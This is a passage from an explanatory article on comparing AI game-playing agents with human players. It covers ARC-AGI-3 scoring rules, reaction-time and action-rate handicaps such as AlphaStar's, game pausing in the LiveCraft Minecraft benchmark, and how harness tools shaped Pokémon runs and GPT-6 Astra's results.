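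The second-best and median rules give the same baseline when only two or three people complete a level. With three, the second-best player is the median, and with two, the median rule uses the slower player, who is also the second-best. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people completed the last level, which carries the most weight, so its baseline is the same under both rules. One unusual player can also move the baseline most on levels with so few finishers.

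Because of the change, a score from March 2026 can't be compared with a later one unless someone recalculates it. In one place, the revised technical report still describes the baseline as the second-best playthrough.

### What the launch scores meant

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure is the share of games that at least two people solved, while the AI figure is an average efficiency score with a squared penalty. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* noted at the time that the benchmark did not measure people and machines on the same scale. If ARC Prize had scored every human attempt at the public games as it scored the models, the human average would have been below 100%, because more than half of the attempts ended with levels unfinished.

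An agent can score 0.26% without solving any game, so the figure does not mean that models solved about one game in 400. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so an agent that completes only the first level, at baseline efficiency, earns 1/21, or 4.8%. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a set of 55 games. An agent that earned 4.8% in three of them and completed no level in the other 52 would score 0.26%.

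The gap between people and models was still real. Every game in the benchmark had been too hard for the models but manageable for at least two members of the public. A scale that counted only completed levels would also have put the models near the bottom.

The launch scores are for models in a minimal set-up with no added tools. In a variant of the game tr87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% in that set-up and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, but on bp35 it scored 0% with or without the harness. The launch scores were also out of date by September, when GPT-6 Astra's results came out.

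The models' scores also depend on the version. The Decoder listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.37%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.26% and Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. The revised technical report puts Opus first with 0.5%, followed by Gemini at 0.4% and GPT-5.4 at 0.2%. The new rule has an easier baseline and a higher maximum, so it cannot lower the score of a given run. GPT-5.4's fall must have another cause, such as a different run or setting.

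### The cut-off on actions

People and agents also faced different limits. Participants had at most half an hour. Mainly to save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The organisers call this cutoff's effect on scores negligible, since a level that took more than five times the baseline would earn less than 4% anyway.

Han and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol images of the games, raised the action limit to 2,000 per game, and raised the time limit from 12 hours to 48. Its score rose from 47.3 to 51.7. A likely reason is that levels come in sequence. Completing a level very slowly adds almost nothing to the score, but it lets the agent reach later levels, which carry more weight.

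### Wins, points, time and actions

Besides counting actions, a tester can score a game by wins, points, game time or wall-clock time. The choice can change whether people or agents appear to be ahead.

Wins and completed games are easy to understand, but they don't show by how much a player won or fell short. Han and colleagues' agent completed 63% of GameWorld's tasks and scored 79% with credit for partial progress. Counting only completed tasks treats an agent that fell just short the same as one that never started.

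Points mean different things in different games. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 popular games so that people and models could play them under the same scoring. They recruited 106 people, who each played ten randomly chosen games for two minutes per game, and expressed each model's points as a percentage of the median human's. Unlike the human-normalised score for Atari, this scale does not subtract what random play would earn, so a model can get credit for pressing buttons at random.

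To combine games, Ying and colleagues used the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. Two games at 400 and 25 have a geometric mean of 100, whereas their ordinary average is 212.5. The geometric mean stops one huge score from dominating, but it gives very low scores a large effect, and a single zero would make the whole result zero. The team therefore counted anything below 1 as 1. In early 2026, the models got almost nowhere in 30% to 40% of the games and usually reached 10% to 30% of the human median in the rest, so the best model's combined score of 8.5 doesn't describe its typical result on a game. Later agents have done much better. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Han and colleagues' harness scored between 120 and 149 in three runs on the ten public games, above the median human.

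Ying and colleagues gave both sides two minutes of game time, but paused the game every second while a model chose its next moves. The models took 24 to 36 minutes of wall-clock time, 12 to 18 times as long as people. Wall-clock time includes the models' thinking, which game time leaves out, but it also includes delays unrelated to skill, such as a slow connection to the model or a person taking a break.

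Action counts don't include thinking. ARC-AGI-3 counts only inputs that affect the game, so an agent can reason for hours or run a program to test its plan without adding to its total. Han and colleagues gave the same model the game either as images or as grids of numbers. The scores were similar and the number of actions differed only slightly, but the model used 71.9 million tokens (the pieces of text and image it processes) per game with grids and 30.7 million with images. There is no comparable measure of how much human players think about each move.

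Because of the maximum in the RHAE formula, the score also does not show how far an agent beats the baseline. Using Claude Opus 5.0, Han and colleagues' agent scored 100 on the public games in 7,302 actions, 57% fewer than the baseline total of 17,135. An agent that matched the baseline on every level, using all 17,135 actions, would also have scored 100.

Reporting several units from the same run makes such differences visible. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent completed all 25 public games, used about half as many actions as the baseline overall, and scored 99. It lost the other point on one game, ls20, where it took 1,135 actions against a baseline of 776 and scored 75.

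## Reaction time, action rate and pausing the game

ARC-AGI-3's games advance only when the player acts, so an agent can think for an hour before each move without being penalized. Most commercial games keep running while the player thinks, so whoever reacts sooner or presses more buttons has an advantage that may have little to do with planning. Testers slow down scripted and trained agents, which usually react much faster than people, and often pause the game for language models, which usually react much more slowly.

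### The parts of a reaction delay

*Reaction delay* is the time between an event appearing in the game and the player's response taking effect. For a person, it includes the time for the display to show the event, the eyes and brain to register it, the brain to choose a response, the hand to move, and the controller to pass the press to the game. For an agent, it includes the time for software to capture the picture or read the game's data, the network to compute a response (*inference*), and the harness to send the input.

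The table shows how these parts might add up. The numbers are invented for illustration, except for the person's total of 230 milliseconds. That is the average reaction time of professional players of Blade & Soul, a game with one-on-one duels, according to *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019).

| Person | ms | Agent | ms |
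|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 15 | Capture | 17 |
| Perception | 70 | Inference | 30 |
| Decision | 80 | Input | 8 |
| Hand | 50 | | |
| Controller | 15 | | |
| Total | 230 | Total | 55 |

At 60 frames a second, 230 milliseconds is about 14 frames and 55 is about three. If an attack lands ten frames after it becomes visible, the person can block it only by guessing, while the agent can wait to see it and block it every time. The tester should delay the agent by a further 175 milliseconds to match the two. Adding the full 230 would bring the agent's total to 285, or about 17 frames, and put it at a disadvantage.

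People also take longer to react when they have more to work out. Pressing a key when a light comes on is quicker than deciding which of several opponents to deal with, so one fixed reaction time can't represent human players in every situation.

### Agents with human-like delays

DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents show how much the choice of interval matters. They played a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena, in which two teams try to steal each other's flag and players can "tag" opponents to send them back to their base. The agents saw a coarse 84-by-84-pixel picture of the game and acted through a simulated gamepad. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) compared them with 40 people who had experience of such games. After an opponent came into view, the agents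 took 258 milliseconds on average to attempt a tag, and people took 559.

That interval is longer than a simple reaction because the player usually has to turn towards the opponent before tagging. It also depends partly on luck, since a player may already be facing the right way. The researchers therefore call it a proxy for reaction time. The agents were also more accurate, hitting with 80% of their tags compared with 48% for people, although people did better at long range.

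To measure how much these advantages mattered, the team impaired the agents without retraining them and had them play the game's scripted bots. With accuracy reduced to about the human level, the agents still won more often than people did, though their margin in flags was similar. Slower tagging did not affect the win rate until the average time to a successful tag reached 448 milliseconds, when the rate dropped to 85%. People needed 627 milliseconds, so the test never slowed the agents to human speed.

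Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) provided better evidence in a follow-up study, training new *Capture the Flag* agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds (16 frames) late. If this delay simply added to the 258 milliseconds the earlier agents took to attempt a tag, the new agents would take about 525, close to the human 559. Intermediate players won 12% of their games against the delayed agents, and strong players won 21%. Testers looking for the agents' weaknesses won 30%, compared with 25% for a pair of professional testers against the earlier, undelayed agents. The delayed agents also tagged opponents about as often as people did. Faster reactions therefore don't explain most of the agents' lead.

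In the Blade & Soul experiment, Oh and colleagues matched the agents' delay to professional players' reaction times and gave both sides the same character class and skills. They trained three agents to fight in different styles and tested them against two professionals in private and three more at the game's 2018 world championship.

| Agent's style | Average length of its games | Won–lost against professionals | Win rate |
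|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 67 seconds | 11–1 | 92% |
| Balanced | 92 seconds | 5–7 | 42% |
| Defensive | 180 seconds | 5–5 | 50% |

The game lengths come from a separate measurement of each style, not from these matches. All three agents had the same delay, so the delay cannot explain the difference between 92% and 42%. In interviews after the private test, the players said that people often need a break between exchanges and that the aggressive agent never allowed one. The delay slowed each of the agent's responses, but the agent could still keep attacking without tiring. The private testers chose how many games to play against each style, which partly determined the combined win rate of 62%. At the championship, the agents won three games out of seven.

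Delay matters less when a player can predict what is coming. Sony AI's racing agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, normally responded within about 23 to 30 milliseconds. Its developers reported in 2022 that they had retrained it with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and that all three versions still lapped faster than any human. A car at 200 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres in 250 milliseconds, but these were time trials on an empty track, where a driver can prepare for each corner because it is always in the same place. The experiment shows that Sophy did not need superhuman reactions to beat human lap times, but it did not test how a delayed Sophy would respond to another car swerving in front of it.

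OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent that beat a professional team, initially reacted in about 80 milliseconds. In 2018 OpenAI raised this to 200 milliseconds and reported no visible change in how the agent played, crediting its performance more to teamwork than to reflexes. Even with the delay, the agent received every visible unit's data without clicking, whereas a person has to see, decide and move the hand again for each click. In the thesis *AlphaStar*, Choi (2020), who helped develop that agent, adds that OpenAI Five's five players shared their observations. Human players have to tell each other what they see, which takes far longer than 200 milliseconds.

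### AlphaStar and the problem of bursts

A reaction-time limit delays the start of an agent's response but doesn't slow the actions that follow. Suppose ten badly hurt soldiers in a strategy game need to retreat, and an agent and a person both notice after 230 milliseconds. An agent that can command units directly orders all ten back almost at once. The person has to click on each soldier and then on a safe spot, which takes 20 inputs. At five accurate clicks a second, the last soldier leaves after about four seconds, by which time it may be dead.

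Testers therefore also limit the *action rate*, which players usually count in actions per minute (APM). Averages are a poor basis for the limit because they hide bursts. Suppose one player makes four inputs every second for a minute, while another makes two a second for 50 seconds and then 14 a second (840 APM) during a ten-second battle. Both average 240 APM, but the second player has much finer control when it matters most.

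The main objection to AlphaStar's first matches concerned its action rate. In December 2018, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent won all ten games against two professionals, Grzegorz Komincz and Dario Wünsch, though Wünsch was not playing the race (one of the game's three factions) that he uses professionally. DeepMind published the results in January 2019. In the replay of the second game against Komincz, AlphaStar looked slower than its opponent, averaging about 180 actions a minute against his 270, and reaching 495 against his 615 in the busiest five seconds. But Komincz's busiest seconds came early on, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building to little effect, whereas AlphaStar's came in battle, when it was giving precise orders to individual units.

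The other objection was about the camera. A person sees one part of the battlefield in detail and a small map of the rest, and must keep moving the camera. The version of AlphaStar that won the ten games could see details across the whole map at once, except where the game hides enemy units, as it does for human players. A prototype with a limited camera lost another game to Komincz, which DeepMind showed live in January. That loss is weak evidence of the camera's effect, because it was only one game and the prototype had also had less training.

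Some critics objected less to the match conditions than to the way DeepMind described them. Shamus (2019), in *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, called AlphaStar remarkable and said he could accept conditions that favoured it, but he objected to claims implying that the agent had played under human-like speed restrictions. A column in The Escapist disputed the claim that the matches took place "without any game restrictions".

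DeepMind tightened the limits for a later version, which played on the game's public server. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe three of them, which they developed with professional players and the game's publisher:

- **Action rate.** The agent could make at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five-second window, or 264 a minute.
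- **Camera.** It had to move a camera to get full information about an area, and this used up some of its actions.
- **Delay.** About 110 milliseconds passed between the game producing an observation and the agent's action taking effect.

Reporting only the figure of 110 milliseconds would make AlphaStar seem faster to react than it was. After each observation, the agent chose when to look again, waiting 370 milliseconds on average and sometimes several seconds. If something unexpected happened just after it had looked, it would typically respond after about 480 milliseconds. If the event happened just before the next look, it could respond after 110 milliseconds.

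The rate limit still allowed bursts. The game advances in steps of 45 milliseconds, so an agent acting on every step could use all 22 actions in about one second and then do nothing for four. The game's own counter, which does not count actions in the same way as DeepMind's limit, gives these figures for the matches on the public server:

| Race | AlphaStar: average | People: average | AlphaStar: 99.9th percentile | People: 99.9th percentile | AlphaStar: maximum | People: maximum |
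|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 554 | 789 | 755 | 890 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 537 | 907 | 621 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 823 | 1,663 | 1,192 | 4,199 |

AlphaStar's rate is lower in every column, but a human peak of 4,199 actions a minute is 70 a second, far faster than anyone can press separate keys. Players can reach such rates by holding a key down, so that the game repeats a command such as "build another unit". A computer can execute a different, exact command at every step, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the two kinds of action hard to compare.

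AlphaStar kept other advantages. It could select any group of its units wherever they were, and could target places outside the camera view more accurately than people can, though less accurately inside it. In a public question-and-answer session, Vinyals and Silver, two of the developers, said the agent still received a list of everything it had built. DeepMind (2019) nevertheless wrote that AlphaStar had played "using the same maps and conditions as human players". That was roughly true of the server and the maps, but not of what the agent perceived.

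Under these limits, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server, but as Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* pointed out, it still could not beat the very best. Wünsch said the new version felt fair and that its control, though excellent, was not beyond what a person could theoretically achieve. He is an expert, but he was not independent, because he had become a co-author of the paper. The new version also played all three races on four maps instead of one race on one map, so nobody can tell how much of the change in results came from the limits.

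The team also tested the limits separately, in a simplified version of training. Lowering the cap on actions made the agent much weaker, and the camera limit made it somewhat weaker. Raising the cap also made it weaker, possibly because the agent then spent its training perfecting its control of individual units instead of exploring strategies.

### Choosing a handicap

An imposed delay should bring the agent's total reaction time up to the human total, measured between the same two points. The tester also has to decide whether to train the agent with the delay. An agent that first plays with the delay during the test will aim at places its opponents have already left, so it may do badly because the delay is unfamiliar. An agent trained with the delay can learn to predict where opponents will be, as people do. The capture-the-flag team tried both, first impairing finished agents and then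 training new ones with the delay.

A cap on the action rate works better if it covers both a short and a long window, such as a second and a minute. The tester should base it on people's action rates in battles, excluding repeated and pointless inputs, which raise the human figures without helping the player. Capping the number of actions does not make them less precise, so to limit precision the tester has to reduce the agent's accuracy directly, as Jaderberg and colleagues did by impairing its ability to fire.

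A camera limit forces an agent to choose where to look, but the harness can still give it exact positions and health for everything in view, so the agent doesn't have to read the screen. People have to estimate some of those values and may overlook others.

Testing at several delays shows how quickly the agent's advantage shrinks as the delay grows, which a test at one delay can't show. If an agent wins 90% of its games with no delay, 88% at 150 milliseconds and 85% at 300, little of its advantage comes from fast reactions, but if its win rate falls from 90% to 40%, much of it does. The range of delays has to include human reaction time, and the tester may have to train a separate agent for each delay, which takes a lot of compute.

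Some people reply that none of this is necessary because speed is a real ability. Professional players are faster than amateurs, and nobody asks them to slow down. Hand speed is also not the main limit in StarCraft. Komincz could reach 615 actions a minute when the actions did not matter, but players in battle need time to work out which orders to give. On this view, an agent that decides faster is better at StarCraft, and a report only has to state that it was faster.

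A fast agent's win shows that it beat its opponent, but it is weaker evidence of good strategy, because designers balance the units in games like StarCraft around what human hands can do. Vinyals and colleagues argue that removing the human limits changes the nature of the game, since some strategies stop working against a player with perfect control. An agent may win with a simple plan that would fail if a person tried it. Speed doesn't guarantee a win, though, as earlier StarCraft bots issued tens of thousands of actions a minute and still lost to strong amateurs. A fast agent's win may therefore come from speed, strategy or both, and separating them takes an experiment that limits the agent's speed.

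### When the game waits for the agent

Language models have the opposite problem. A model may need half a minute to read a screenshot, reason about it and choose an action. Many testers therefore pause the game until the model responds, which also changes the task. Choi similarly argues that chess without time limits becomes a much simpler problem of searching through moves, while a limit of one microsecond would leave hardly any room for planning.

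*LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests the same agents with and without pausing the game to measure how much pausing helps. The benchmark uses Minecraft, a game about gathering materials, building and surviving. Eight of its tasks, such as making iron tools or finding diamonds, are stages on the way to defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The score for each stage is the percentage of its checkpoints that the agent reaches.

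In the real-time setting (RT), the game keeps running while the model thinks. In the turn-based setting (TB), it stops between the model's calls and runs only while an action is being carried out. The researchers combined each setting with three ways of playing:

- **Screen.** The agent sees screenshots and uses a keyboard and mouse.
- **Basic tools.** The agent receives the state of the game as text and gives commands such as "mine this block".
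- **Macro tools.** A single command starts a long routine, such as finding a path or fighting the dragon.

When the models played in real time using the screen, they took 14 to 45 seconds on average for each call. That is at least 60 times the 230-millisecond reaction time of a professional Blade & Soul player. Until the next call, the character stood still with no keys pressed, even if zombies were attacking it.

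These are the average scores on the eight stages:

| Model | Screen, RT | Screen, TB | Basic tools, RT | Basic tools, TB | Macro tools, RT | Macro tools, TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.3 | 38.4 | 51.2 | 81.0 | 98.9 | 94.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.7 | 21.0 | 48.0 | 70.5 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 12.8 | 21.4 | 35.0 | 45.2 | 94.2 | 83.8 |
| GPT-6-astra | 11.5 | 15.8 | 28.6 | 75.7 | 80.6 | 87.2 |
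| Average | 20.6 | 24.2 | 40.7 | 68.1 | 92.3 | 90.2 |

Pausing the game added about 4 points when agents used the screen, 27 with the basic tools and none with the macro tools. Agents using the screen mostly failed because they misread what they saw, controlled the character badly or got lost, and extra time to think didn't fix that. With the basic tools, they knew what was around them and could act reliably, so time became the main obstacle. Pausing then raised the number of stages completed in full from 4 of 32 to 14. The macro tools need so few decisions from the model that its slowness hardly matters.

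Each model played each stage only once in each setting, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. GPT-6-astra's large gain from pausing with the basic tools may also have another cause, because it often gave up long before its time ran out. In real time, it ended seven of its eight runs with these tools itself. Without GPT-6-astra, the average gain from pausing with these tools is about 21 points instead of 27, which is still large.

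Pausing also left agents less time to play, because each stage had a two-hour limit in wall-clock time and thinking counted toward it even while the game stood still. With the screen, an average paused run covered only 3 to 19 minutes of game time, depending on the model, compared with 23 to 107 minutes in real time. The shorter playing time may be why DeepSeek's score fell. Paused agents would probably have scored higher if the limit had been on game time, because thinking would not have used it up.

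Comparing deaths per run can mislead when pausing changes how much play a run contains. With the screen, DeepSeek's agent died 27 times per run in real time and 0.9 times when the game paused, but the paused runs contained far less play. Per hour of game time, its death rate fell only from 19.9 to 7.3. Across all four models, the rate fell from 10.5 to 5.7.

Xie and colleagues also ran the game at half and quarter speed. Death rates rose for some models and fell for others, and no agent completed a stage. The models did not keep a steady pace. GPT-6-astra left far longer gaps between its calls at half speed than at full speed, so slowing the game did not reliably give it more time to react.

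A comparison with people has to account for the pause. In its paused runs with the screen, Claude Opus 5.5 played an average of 19 minutes of game time, but seven of the eight runs used the full two hours of real time. Anyone comparing the agent with a person who played for 19 minutes without stopping needs both figures. The tester can also let people pause in the same way, so that both sides have time to think. If the claim is that the agent can play the game as people do, it has to play in real time, as Lumine 2 did when it finished Cyberpunk 2077.

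The effect of pausing also depends on the game. LiveCraft includes 20 maps built by players, and 14 of them centre on exploration, navigation and puzzles. On these, agents with basic tools averaged 28.0 in real time and 25.9 with pauses, so pausing gave them no advantage. The other six maps involve timed jumps, falls or combat, and no real-time setting averaged more than 5 points on them. Pausing raised the average to 11.2 with the basic tools, but left it at 1.9 with the screen. Even with pauses, the game runs while an action is carried out, so an agent cannot correct a misjudged jump in mid-air.

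## Information, tools and outside help

Tools changed the scores of LiveCraft's Minecraft agents more than pausing the game did. In real time, the agents averaged about 72 points more with macro tools than with only the screen. Anyone comparing such an agent with a human player needs to know what the harness did for the model and whether the person had similar help.

Harnesses give eight main kinds of help:

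| Help | What the model gets | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading game memory | Exact values from the running game, such as the character's position | Good eyesight, if the value is on the screen; none if the game hides it |
| Labelled maps | Coordinates, marks on walls and doors, or a map of places already visited | A printed map, or the player's own memory |
| Pathfinding | A route to a chosen spot, often with the key presses | A satnav, which few games provide |
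| Notes | Text that the harness stores and shows again later | Memory, or pen and paper |
| Code execution | A place to write and run programs | A calculator or spreadsheet; few players write programs |
| Walkthrough | Instructions for finishing the game | A strategy guide |
| Coaching by a stronger model | Advice when the agent is stuck | A better player sitting alongside |
| Repairs by the developer | Changes to the harness or its instructions during the run | None in an ordinary game |

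If an agent's tool has a human equivalent, that makes the comparison fairer only if the people in the baseline could use the equivalent. For example, anyone can keep notes on paper, but ARC-AGI-3's testers had no scratch pad.

### Claude and Gemini in 2025

Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are nearly identical games from 1996. The player explores towns and caves, catches creatures, trains them in turn-based battles, and must beat eight gym leaders and then a final group of opponents. Very little happens until the player presses a button, so slow models can play. In early 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude playing Red. Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, then began streaming Google's Gemini playing Blue, and viewers soon treated the two streams as a race.

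Both models had more than the picture to work from. Claude's screenshots carried coordinates, with impassable squares in red and passable ones in cyan. The harness added text about the state of the game, read from the game's memory, and a navigation tool walked the character to any square on the screen Claude picked. Claude also kept notes, and a second copy of the model reviewed its play and offered advice.

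Zhang's account, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), lists different aids. Gemini received screenshots with a grid, along with its position, its team and map details from the game's memory. It also had a text map that filled in as the character explored; Claude had no such map. Gemini had no tool that walked to a chosen square, but it could call other copies of itself, one to plan routes and another to solve boulder-pushing puzzles. Every 25 turns, an observer copy reviewed the last 100 actions and suggested what to do next, drawing on any knowledge the model had of the game.

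Zhang kept adjusting the harness during the first run. He maintains that he gave Gemini no specific hints, except for telling it to talk to a certain character twice to get a key, because of a bug in the game. For the second run, he promised to intervene only if a limitation of the system left Gemini stuck, and then to improve the system and restart from the beginning. This rule is sound because a run in which the harness changes partway does not properly test either version.

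In April 2025 Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude in about a third as many actions. Zhang nevertheless asked people not to treat the streams as a benchmark, because the two models had different tools and received different information.

*Research Notes*, an anonymous post from the same month, describes a more direct comparison, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 played Pokémon Red with one harness. The author was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude when both had the same help. The author suggested, without testing it, that Gemini's lead on the streams might have come from its ability to recognise a kind of tree that the player has to cut down, which Claude could not tell from ordinary trees. The harness could not be completely identical for all three models, because each responded best to a different format of the same information.

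### Hours, steps and frames

Several agents have since finished a Pokémon game, but their developers have published different measures of how much effort it took:

| Agent | Game | Date | Published effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | 2025 | 406 hours |
| GPT-5 | Red | August 2025 | 6,470 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | May 2026 | Steps, with more button presses in each than earlier Claude models made |
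| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed, a remake of Red | June 2026 | None |
| Jev | Red | September 2026 | 37 hours 40 minutes, $1.65 |

Hours usually mean wall-clock time, which depends partly on how fast a company's servers respond and can differ greatly from game time. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, a July 2026 blog post by qingze, describes a session with Fable 5 on FireRed that lasted 6 hours and 45 minutes, while the game's clock advanced about 19 minutes. This is odd, because qingze also reports that the game ran in real time and never paused.

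A step is usually one turn of the model, which can include several button presses. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* treats GPT-5's 6,470 steps as steps taken by the game's main character and the drop from o3's 18,184 steps as time saved, but the figures don't support either interpretation.

Step counts are not comparable even between two runs of the same project. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon*, a post by people who followed the Claude stream, explains that Hershey changed the harness fairly often. For Opus 4.7 he added tools for enlarging part of the screen and storing screenshots. Earlier changes had removed some hints about the picture and the second copy of Claude that gave advice. Opus 4.7 could also queue more button presses per turn, and one commenter thought it would probably have needed more presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same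 progress. About two months before Claude finished, Gemini had completed Pokémon Blue with a harness comparable to Claude's. Gemini did this without the text map, the route planner or the boulder helper, but it could still write programs to find routes.

*SpeedrunBench* (2026) counts frames, which can be counted the same way for people and agents. The human record for reaching the first badge in Pokémon Blue is about 40,435 frames, or 11 minutes at 60 frames a second. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, or about 44 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol took seven times as long as the record holder, and Grok 4.6 almost twelve times. The frame count leaves out any thinking the model does while the game is paused, and it doesn't measure how much help the agent had.

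### The PokéAgent Challenge

Gemini 3 Pro finished a game in 173 hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the cave before the final opponents. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that no meaningful comparison of these results is possible because the runs used such different games, harnesses and measures.

In a 2025 competition, every agent played the same route through Pokémon Emerald, which has 15 milestones and ends with the first gym leader, Roxanne. Agents saw the game's picture and a little data about their team, such as levels and health. The organisers withheld the state of puzzles, moving obstacles, items and the moves each creature knew, so that agents still had to read the screen. They ranked agents by milestones reached, then by time, then by number of actions. Each set of button presses an agent sent counted as one action, however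 many presses it contained. The game kept running while agents chose their next action.

| Player | Time to beat Roxanne |
|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | 18 min |
| Heatz, the winning team | 40 min 13 s |
| Average human player | 1 h 22 min |
| Best agent that relied purely on a language model | 1 h 29 min |
| Organisers' harness with Gemini 3 Flash (average) | about 2 h 24 min |

Heatz won by time but needed 1,608 actions, while Deepest, which finished fifth, needed only 649. Heatz got much of its help before timing started. The team used a language model to split the route into smaller goals and write a script for each, then trained neural networks to copy the scripts and improved the networks by trial and error.

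The competition standardised the route, the information and the scoring, but each team brought its own harness. Karten and colleagues therefore treat the results as measures of a model and a harness together. To separate the two, they ran five models in their own harness and also tried models in the harnesses of coding assistants such as Claude Code. They describe each harness by what it shows the model, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gives and any extra training of the model. Without a harness, the models completed essentially none of the route. Even models that succeeded in the organisers' harness did badly in the coding assistants' harnesses, because the agents lost track of where they were in the game over thousands of decisions.

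### Jev

Jev's September 2026 run of Pokémon Red shows how much of a game a harness can take over. Jev, a decision model rather than a language model, finished the game in 37 hours and 40 minutes at a cost of $1.65. In *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, Downing (2026) uses the headline to contrast this run with chatbots that "stalled for months" and to mention that Claude Opus 5 coached Jev through its dead ends.

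A player of Pokémon Red has to make several kinds of decision, and in this run most of them were not Jev's:

- **What to do next in the story.** A preset guide supplied the goals.
- **Where the character is and what surrounds it.** The harness read this from the game's memory.
- **How to get to the goal.** The harness used A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route on a grid. It repeatedly extends whichever path has the smallest sum of distance already covered and estimated distance left.
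- **What to do when stuck.** Opus 5 gave advice.
- **Which option to take.** Jev chose from a list.

In *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, Mathiesen has a character from the game admit that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". Mathiesen built the project, and his company sells an assistant that guides users through apps, so the line is also an advertisement, but it still makes clear that Jev's goals came from the guide. His page links to the code and to a video that shows each of Jev's decisions and the odds it gave.

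The contrast with chatbots is therefore misleading. Claude had to choose its own goals and plan any route that went beyond the edge of the screen, and its long delays came largely from this work. The low cost probably has the same explanation, because A* and a preset guide cost almost nothing to run, while every decision by a language model costs money. Readers would also need to know whether the $1.65 includes Opus 5's coaching.

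It would be fair to say that Jev finished Pokémon Red by choosing from lists of options, with help from a guide, a route planner and a stronger model. The run does not show that Jev can find its way through the game. It might show that Jev chooses well in battles, but only if other ways of choosing from the same lists do worse.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

The Pokémon runs changed the model, the game and the help all at once. In September 2026 ARC Prize instead gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same ARC-AGI-3 games with two different harnesses. The standard harness sends back the text of earlier turns without the model's reasoning, and drops the oldest turns when they no longer fit. The model can keep a fact in view only by writing it into its replies. The other harness uses the provider's own features for keeping that reasoning and condensing old turns, which had already helped GPT-5.6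 Sol. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did, which it calls effort:

| Reasoning effort | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness: score | 35.2% | 17.5% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| Provider's features: score | 96.7% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Standard harness: cost | $49,791 | $38,166 | $48,090 | $40,705 | $37,317 | $26,098 |
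| Provider's features: cost | $23,457 | $21,298 | $19,285 | $18,817 | $18,147 | $17,332 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each harness's best score and come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap ranges from 36 points at max to more than 80 at low. More reasoning mostly raised the score with the standard harness but made little difference when the model kept its earlier reasoning. Keeping the earlier reasoning was also cheaper at every level.

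The provider's features do for Astra what ordinary memory does for a person. Someone who moves a block to test an idea still remembers the idea a minute later, so it is reasonable to use these features when comparing Astra with people.

In the max-effort run with the provider's features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. The baseline leaves out people who gave up, so they do not make Astra look better. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, even when an AI could solve the games.

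People cost far less than Astra. They attempted about nine games in a session, so they were paid $12.78 per game attempted, plus a bonus for each game they completed. ARC Prize gives only the total cost of Astra's runs, which works out to about $342 per game if the 99.9% run covered all 55 games on which ARC Prize tests commercial models. If people completed 42% of the games they attempted, as they did on the public games, each completed game cost about $35 in pay, a tenth of Astra's cost. Pay and computing bills measure different things, though. ARC Prize points out that the fee mostly buys people's time and willingness to take the test.

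ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a protected space for running code. Astra built its own tools for each game. In tu93, a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to solve mazes, then one for combat and another for patrols. It also wrote one to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize therefore credits the result to the model and its tools together. The human testers had no maze solver, and with one they might also have needed fewer actions. The run with the provider's features is therefore better evidence for the claim that Astra learns games more efficiently than people.

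### Which part of the harness made the difference

Astra's two harnesses differed in several ways at once, so we can't tell from its scores which difference mattered. Lencevicius (2026) changed one part of the harness at a time in *When the Harness Decides Success*.

He began with an artificial test of memory. In each episode, the model saw a fact, did some routine work, and later had to pick that fact from ten options. When the harness kept the full history, the low-cost model GPT-6 Luna was right in all 200 episodes. When the harness dropped old turns, the model was still right in all 200 if it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 if it could not, which is about what guessing would give. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same contrast. Forgetting therefore matters most for things the player sees only once or has to work out, such as the rule behind a puzzle. It matters less for things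 still on the screen, such as the colour of a building, because the model can look again.

He then ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four ARC-AGI-3 games with four versions of the harness:
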